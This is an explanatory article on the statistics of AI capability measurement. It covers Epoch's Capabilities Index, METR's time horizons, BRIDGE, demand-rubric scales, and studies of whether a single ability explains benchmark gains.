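A better evaluation set-up can be mistaken for a better model. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a harness that lifts a score from 50% to 60% raises the ability implied by that benchmark by 0.4 units, or about nine months of progress at the usual rate. If that is one of seven benchmarks with equal influence, the model's overall estimate rises by only about 0.06, or five to six weeks. Combining benchmarks dilutes the effect of set-ups that differ at random, but not the effect of a favourable set-up that a developer uses for all its published scores.

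Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their flattering results, but points out that its own evaluations and independent leaderboards are published whatever the outcome.

Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers report with those they don't. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference may be due to chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect of a few months. Epoch AI also says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index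 understates how far these models trail the leading closed models.

The other practical difficulty is that many models have scores on only a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues relaxed the rule that a model needs more than three scores, the overall results stayed similar, but more models got implausibly high or low ability estimates. Estimates for early models are especially uncertain. In the fit with older data, estimated ability rose by 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many users found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later gain less noticeable, but they warn that the early estimates rest on little data.

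The AI company Anthropic had the same problem when it built its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Trying a different curve

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a clipped line, where the score rises linearly with ability but can't go below 0% or above 100%.

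| Curve | R² | Mean squared error | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Clipped line | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

The clipped line has slightly smaller errors, but the logistic curve does slightly better on the AIC, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two perform about equally well.

This is reassuring about prediction, but the distances on the scale are less certain. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 85% to 95% three times as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while the clipped line makes the two gains equal. The observed scores provide little reason to prefer either answer, and so little support for reading equal steps on the scale as equal gains in ability.

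### The current index

The ECI started from this method but has since changed. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch no longer anchors the scale on WinoGrande. Instead, it fixes the origin and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI scale and 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

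Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the benchmark slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

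At 13 points a year, the climb from 20% to 80% would take about a year on ARC-AGI and more than two and a half years on WeirdML.

### How Epoch states the uncertainty

Epoch has changed how it estimates uncertainty twice. The error bars in the paper show how far one model's ability can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they measure sensitivity, not probability. Later, Epoch used a bootstrap, which refits the index many times on randomly resampled data and measures how much each estimate varies. In the list Epoch used on 1 September 2026, based on 500 such samples, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. It leads the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.8 points.

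Epoch now fits the index with a Bayesian model. For each model it evaluates, it publishes the posterior mean of the model's ability and a 90% credible interval (5th to 95th percentile). Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows models to be compared directly.

Comparing two models directly is useful because their intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly ahead. If both were tested on mostly the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both models' estimates in the same direction and leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged. With a Bayesian fit, Epoch can calculate the gap in each of thousands of plausible versions of the scale and count how often one model is ahead.

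Epoch fixes the two anchor models at 130 and 150 in each of those versions. The anchors' scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors.

The Bayesian fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives less weight to those whose scores scatter widely around the predictions. This partly answers the complaint that every benchmark counts equally. Splitting a benchmark in two would still give it extra weight, because the fit treats the halves as independent evidence.

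The fit also assumes less noise towards the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically miss by ten points when the expected score is 50%, the assumed miss is about four points when it is 95%. Near-perfect scores therefore have more influence on the fit. At that noise level, a score of 95% has about a quarter of the influence of a score of 50%, compared with a twenty-eighth under least squares.

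The beta distribution, which Epoch uses to describe the scatter of scores, cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9% and 0% with 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is plausible because the logit of 99.9% is 6.9, while the logit of 99% is 4.6. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, replacing 100% with 99% instead of 99.9% would lower the implied ability by 11 ECI points. A model's other scores would reduce the effect, but a strong model may have several perfect scores.

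Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. Models that qualify keep their extreme scores, so the rule only reduces the problem.

### How far past scores move

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a new benchmark or model can change the scores of old ones. It describes these shifts as slight. Readers can check this by using the two anchor models to convert the paper's estimates to ECI points, then comparing them with the list of 1 September 2026.

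| Model | Paper's estimate | Converted to ECI | September 2026 list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |
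| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 | anchor |

Excluding the anchors, 14 models appear in both lists. Their scores changed by an average of 0.9 points, up or down, and by at most 2.3. Some of this may come from different reasoning settings, which the paper specifies and the September list does not. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, rose 2.3 points, from 138.8 at its high setting in an earlier edition from Epoch AI to 141.1 in the September list.

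The choice of benchmarks can change a score more than refitting does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra overall, but 170 using only mathematics benchmarks and 164 using only software engineering benchmarks.

Shifts of a point or two barely affect a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are more than 20 points apart, but they matter much more between neighbouring models. o1-mini is ahead of GPT-4.5 in the paper's estimates but behind it in the September list. The step from o1-mini to o1, two record-setting models released three months apart, grew from 2.9 points to 6.0 between the two editions. The same step could therefore look ordinary in one edition of the index and like a jump in the next, even though neither model had changed.

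## Using human completion time as the difficulty scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, and adding models or benchmarks can shift its old scores. METR's time horizon gets its difficulties from outside the AI results, by measuring how long skilled people take to do each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that call for research or software engineering skills. METR models an AI model's chance of completing a task as

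P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the AI model's horizon and σ is the logistic function. This is the two-parameter item curve with log h as the ability θ and log t as the difficulty b. When t equals h, the probability of success P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β replaces the discrimination a, but it varies by AI model instead of by task. Since METR already has t for every task, it only needs to estimate h and β for each AI model.

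### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI models. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's human time is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyse METR's data using a form of IRT in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

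Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March study of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives eight attempts as typical. The fit finds the h and β that make the results most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

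horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The March study puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A ratio of 10.3 between the two means that β is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.595. The fitted curve then gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
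|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow, since a task has to be ten times longer for the predicted success rate to fall from 80% to 50%.

A model may consistently pass some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one AI model at one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on human time and attempts were independent.

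Much of the shallowness therefore comes from tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI models. This makes β more like a benchmark slope than the discrimination of a single item.

### What an outside scale gains

Hours are easier to understand than logits or index points, but readers often misread them. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI model can work alone. METR notes that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks cover only a few technical fields. In a January note, one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

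The other advantage is that task difficulties don't depend on the AI models under test. METR fits each AI model separately, so a new release cannot change an older model's horizon. A task that no AI model can solve still has a known difficulty if people can complete it, whereas an ordinary IRT fit would show only that the task is hard.

However, changing the tasks changes existing horizon estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from about 26 to 61. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

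### Where human time is a poor guide

The human times are noisy. The March study estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily be a two-hour task. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates on the whole, because of regression to the mean.

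METR also leaves out the people who failed, which biases the times in the other direction. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since multiplying all the times by the same factor does not change the growth rate. The source is a blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

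In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. If these people were unusually fast, all the time horizons would be too short, but the trend would stay the same unless the bias varied with task length.

A more basic assumption is that human time puts tasks in the right order of difficulty for every AI model. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let average difficulty be any smoothly increasing function of human time, and let individual tasks be easier or harder than average for their length. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

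Their version predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures, though much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But after rescaling, their ability estimates are almost the same as the horizons from the simpler fit.

The formula also gives each AI model a single slope for all tasks, so it cannot treat a task with muddled instructions as less informative than a clear one. Because the slopes differ between AI models, their ranking can depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, while a model with a 50% horizon of three hours and β = 1 would have an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. There may be little reason to let the slopes differ, since in METR's March study a single slope shared by all AI models gave the best predictions for task families left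 out of the fit.

### Few tasks at the long end

The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. Sixty-six of them are very short computer tasks, and only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, solving one more can lengthen a model's horizon by hours. Suppose an AI model has a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6, and the suite has 60 equally weighted tasks on which P(1 − P) averages 0.2, while the rest are too easy to affect the estimate. If the slope stays fixed, a small increase in log h raises the expected number of solved tasks by 0.6 × 60 × 0.2 = 7.2 times that increase. One more solved task therefore raises log h by about 1/7.2, or 0.14, which lengthens the horizon by 15%, to nearly 14 hours. The same 15% would add less than two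 minutes to a 12-minute horizon.

The original suite had this weakness at shorter lengths too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors conceded that the time horizon does not use data efficiently. The team chose it because it was easy to interpret, and made only as many tasks as they needed for acceptable error bars.

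The upper end of the estimate is especially uncertain when an AI model solves some of the longest tasks, because few failures remain to show the limit of its ability. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

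METR updated the suite again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than the old ones. This should raise the suite's ceiling, but estimating times for very long tasks brings back the problem of noise.

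### How much the modelling choices matter

METR's March study recalculated the horizons under other reasonable assumptions. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these changes because it was closest to the upper limit of the suite's difficulty. The figures marked "about" for the shared slope and for the 80% horizon on private tasks are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

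| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| One slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
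| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because extra successes shorten the AI model's 50% horizon by three hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Until March, a mistake in METR's software had a similar effect because it penalised steep slopes. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

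The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and concluded that Opus 4.5 did well mainly on longer tasks. The shallow fit probably also explains at least part of that gap.

The private-task result is the most directly relevant to apparent jumps. Dropping the 34 public tasks changed most AI models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The improvement may well be real, but if an earlier model's horizon stayed the same, removing a handful of tasks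 would shrink an apparent 2.5-fold increase to 1.5-fold.

To correct for noisy human times, METR added more noise to them, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to no noise. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. For the best models, METR could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%. In a simpler check, capping all human times at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

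These alternatives generally stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. Errors of this size often obscure the difference between two neighbouring models, though a trend across several years can still be clear.

### Inferring human time from AI results

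Timing skilled people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to predict human times from AI models' results. They fitted an ordinary two-parameter IRT model to passes and failures on several benchmarks at once. The data covered METR's original 170 tasks and four other sets:

- SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues to fix
- 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, each split into three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median and winning a medal
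- GDPval, a set of professional tasks, which Gemini 3 Pro marked
- Cybench, a set of hacking challenges

Only 51% of the possible pairings of AI models and tasks had a result. This seems to have been enough, since randomly deleting half of the results barely changed the order of task difficulties (rank correlation of 0.97).

Liu and colleagues then used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time:

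log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The fit is close, but METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a strong correlation over such a wide range can hide a weak one within a narrower band, such as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

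The predictions for other benchmarks are a better test. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the time the first human team or player took to solve the challenge, but the R² was only 0.45. This can happen if most of the challenges took people similar amounts of time. On SWE-bench Verified, where people had sorted the issues into four time bands, the predictions matched the bands better than GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3 Pro's estimates from the task descriptions.

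On this scale, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours. The conversion to hours relies on METR's tasks and human times, so this result is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues present it as independent.

The doubling time also depends on which variable the regression predicts. Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, which is the right choice for estimating how long a new task would take a person. METR's horizon describes how an AI model performs on tasks of a given human length, which calls for predicting difficulty from human time. With an R² of 0.81, a line fitted that way would mean that each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.7 (2.26^(1/0.81)), and the doubling time would fall from six months to about five.

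*BRIDGE* extends the time scale cheaply and allows tasks to differ in discrimination, but its difficulty estimates again depend on which AI models are included in the fit. It also can't place tasks that no AI model solves, so Liu and colleagues excluded them from the Cybench test. It therefore offers little help at the top of METR's range, where human times are scarcest.

### Scales built from annotated demands

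Researchers can also rate an item's difficulty from its content. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much an item demands of the test-taker, from 0 (nothing) to 5+ (the highest level). Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

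A logic puzzle might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's beliefs. To measure an AI model, Zhou and colleagues plot its success against the level of each demand and derive an ability from each of the 18 curves. They would predict that a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. METR's formula could give only the model's overall chance of success on a task of that length.

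These ability estimates, like METR's horizons but unlike ordinary IRT estimates, do not depend on which other AI models took the test. Rating an item does not require timed human attempts or an AI model that can solve it, so the method could in principle cover tasks that neither *BRIDGE* nor METR can.

The demand scales also separate kinds of difficulty that human time combines. Ten simple additions graded as one item take a person about ten times as long as a single addition and leave more chances for a mistake, but the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues record this as a higher volume with the same demand for quantitative reasoning. METR tries to avoid the problem by excluding long tasks that split easily into independent pieces.

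In tests on 15 language models, the demand ratings predicted success on individual items better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuning, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length before answering gained most on scales such as logical and quantitative reasoning.

The ratings have no unit as familiar as an hour, and the distance between levels depends on the wording of the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues say their scales do not saturate, because the levels have no upper limit in principle. But the current rubrics put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, so measuring progress beyond that level would require finer descriptions and harder items.

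## Whether one rising ability explains the gains

The ECI and METR's time horizon each reduce an AI model to one number, while Zhou and colleagues use 18. One number is enough if it predicts results on items of every kind and difficulty. A rise in that number should then account for the gains on easy, medium and hard items. If it doesn't, performance on some items has changed relative to others in a way the number doesn't capture, and its smooth trend may hide a sudden gain in a more specific ability.

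### Level and shape

In the Rasch model, equal gains in ability can produce very unequal percentage-point gains in score. Here ability rises by one logit in each of two years.

| Item difficulty b | Gain as θ goes from 0 to 1 | Gain as θ goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 points | 1 point |
| 0 | 23 points | 7 points |
| 2 | 15 points | 23 points |
| 4 | 3 points | 15 points |

Only the level of ability has changed, but judging by percentages alone makes it look as if progress has slowed on items of difficulty 0 and taken off on items of difficulty 4.

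Psychometricians have a test for changes that go beyond this. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier or harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. A reading question about cricket, for instance, may favour British pupils over equally able American ones. For AI models, the groups can be earlier and later releases:

logit p = θ − b + δ

Here δ (delta) applies only to later models on hard items. If δ is zero, this is the ordinary Rasch model. If δ is positive, later models' odds of solving hard items are e^δ times higher than their other results would predict.

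### Longer tasks in METR's data

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, compared AI models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. From METR's results for about 33 models, they calculated how fast success rates rose in each period on tasks of different lengths. They then fitted a Rasch model with one rising ability and calculated the gains it predicts for the later period. The table gives all gains in percentage points a year.

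| Human time for the task | Gain before | Gain after | Rasch prediction for after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

A single rising ability can explain the rise from 6 to 37 points on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes without a breakthrough. It predicts a slightly larger rise, and it correctly predicts that scores would improve fastest on these tasks. Meng and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks is the effect shown in the first table, where the fastest gains move to harder items as ability rises.

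This is convincing for tasks between 15 minutes and four hours, but the fit is worse for shorter and longer tasks. On tasks over four hours, the observed gain is 8 points above the prediction, which Meng and colleagues treat as a possible change in shape. The largest error is on tasks of one to four minutes, where the prediction is 14 points too high. Later models seem to have gained less on short tasks and more on the longest ones than one ability can explain.

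The extra gain on the longest tasks might come entirely from newer harnesses, because evaluators usually run newer models with them. When Meng and colleagues restricted the longest tasks to one harness used in both periods, only one later model remained, and its developer had not trained it for reasoning. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, and it has few hard tasks. The extra gain on those tasks, 2.3 points a year, was not statistically significant.

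### A test without harnesses

Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, where a model reads a programming-contest problem and writes the code without a harness. They used results on 1,055 problems for 66 models, 14 of them from before September 2024. People had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard before any of the models attempted them. Average solve rates were 83% on the 322 easy problems, 45% on the 383 medium ones and 18% on the 350 hard ones.

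The analysis first estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then freezes it. If the hard problems also counted towards ability, extra success on them would raise the later models' estimates of θ, and part of the effect would disappear. The second step uses only the hard problems:

logit p = aθ + c + δ

θ is the frozen ability, and c allows each problem to have its own difficulty. The discrimination a is how steeply success on hard problems rises with ability, compared with success on easy and medium ones. Meng and colleagues fix a at a chosen value, estimate δ, and repeat this for other values of a.

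| Pinned discrimination a | Extra gain δ, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |

Their main result is the last row, which assumes that hard problems discriminate exactly as well as the others. An extra 0.40 logits multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, enough to raise a solve rate of 18% to roughly 25%.

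The 18% is an average over all 66 models. Earlier models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt, and later ones solved 27.6%. Subtracting 0.40 logits from the later figure would leave about 20%, so most of the improvement comes from the general rise in ability.

### Why the discrimination has to be pinned

The later models are also more able. In the table, raising a from 0.83 to 1.00 lowers δ by 0.34, which implies that the later models are about two logits ahead on the easy and medium problems. Their success on hard problems could reflect a special advantage there (a positive δ), or success on those problems could rise more steeply with ability (a larger a). The data can barely separate the two explanations. When Meng and colleagues estimated a and δ together in a free two-parameter fit, the results depended on the starting values, and δ sometimes changed sign.

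A simpler approach, which also fails, is to fit an ordinary two-parameter model to all the answers and check whether later AI models do better than predicted on hard problems. In a simulation with a true δ of 0.5, this recovered only 0.016, because the fit absorbed the effect by raising the later models' estimated abilities and changing the estimated difficulty and discrimination of the hard problems.

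Setting a to a fixed value avoids the instability, but the result then depends on that value. The effect disappears if a is above about 1.22, which would mean that hard problems are about a fifth more discriminating than the others. Meng and colleagues think this is unlikely because their best estimate of a is 0.83. That estimate may be too low, since in one of their simulations the same kind of fit returned 0.83 when the true value was 1.0, but even a value of 1.0 would not remove the effect.

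### How far the result reaches

The extra gain holds up in several other checks. It appears in both of LiveCodeBench's main problem sources, Codeforces (+0.79) and AtCoder (+0.30). It is also positive when each model's results include only problems published after its release, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. Extra attempts don't explain it either, since earlier models solved only 7.0% of hard problems at least once in ten tries, compared with the 27.6% that later models solved in one.

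The change looks gradual. Moving the dividing date from about May 2024 to January 2025 raises the estimate of δ from 0.20 to 0.67, before a small correction for bias. If the gain had arrived all at once with o1-preview, the estimate should have been largest with a dividing date near September 2024.

The evidence is much weaker for AI developers in general. OpenAI made 18 of the 66 models, and dropping them cuts the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. Dropping any other developer's models leaves it at 0.44 or higher. The 95% interval excludes zero when Meng and colleagues resample problems, contests or individual models, but it runs from −0.25 to +0.73 when they resample the 11 model families.

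Comparing earlier and later models within the same families gives +0.52, so the effect isn't just a difference between developers. Without OpenAI's models, the figure falls to +0.19, and the interval again includes zero. The evidence for the extra gain is therefore fairly good for OpenAI's models but only suggestive for the rest.

The result also comes only from contest problems, which are short, fully specified and checkable by a program, so it may not apply to long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis on mathematics contests from 2025, but no contest had results for more than two models from before September 2024. The leading closed models from that period are no longer available, so nobody can collect the missing results. Meng and colleagues also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one, which is another reason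 for caution.

Hard contest problems may also require different skills from easy ones. For example, if reasoning models improved mainly at planning an algorithm, and hard problems depend more on planning, δ would be positive. A statistical model with two abilities could then describe the change without treating later models as a special group.

### One ability or several

Multidimensional IRT gives each AI model several abilities and lets each item depend on them to different degrees. With two abilities, a common form is

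logit p = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability counts and d sets how hard the item is. A coding problem might have a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero, while a question about a photograph has the reverse. In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

On general benchmarks, a single ability accounts for much of the variation. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between those in the same category (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% but finds support for up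 to three factors.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains once the common factor is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component captures about half the variance and gives similar positive weights to most of the main benchmarks. The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, and gives positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4.

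The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other extreme. This pattern matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents and the errors in Ho and colleagues' single-ability fit, which underestimated Claude models on coding and overestimated them on images. The fit underestimated Gemini models on images.

The second component may understate how much models differ. Many scores were missing, so Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes unusual models look more typical than they are.

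### Why one factor can dominate

A large common factor doesn't necessarily mean that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Epoch AI points out that correlations between benchmarks are higher when the scores cover models from many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Suppose each benchmark result is the sum of general ability and a separate skill specific to that benchmark, which has a variance of 1. Across several years of releases, general ability might have a variance of 4, and two benchmarks would then have a correlation of 0.8 (4/5). Among models released in the same few months, general ability might have a variance of only 0.25 while the separate skills vary as much as before, and the correlation would fall to 0.2 (0.25/1.25). A single ability can therefore describe the long trend well but poorly predict the difference between two models released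 close together, which is where a jump would appear.

Model size may also explain part of the common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that the leading factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results appears to be a proxy for size. The paper proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and these produce the scores with some measurement error. This model fits the data better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappears. It also predicts results on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

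The cause matters for forecasting. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each skill separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, because customers want models that are good at many things and developers can pay for improvement in all of them. Epoch takes the Claude profile as weak evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a developer could sharply improve one skill by concentrating on it, and there would be less reason to expect other skills to improve too.

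### What the item-level studies find

Items from a single benchmark give a narrower test. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, examined whether the subjects in Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. They used 29 models and the 428 items left after removing the 85 that every model got wrong. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the leading components of the answers, about the same as in a simulation with one ability (3.1%).

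A null result from 29 models could mean that the sample was too small, so they also simulated models with two or three separate abilities. The test detected these abilities 79% of the time when the correlation between them was 0.8, but usually missed them when it was 0.9. The subjects are therefore unlikely to depend on clearly separate abilities, though they could still depend on closely related ones.

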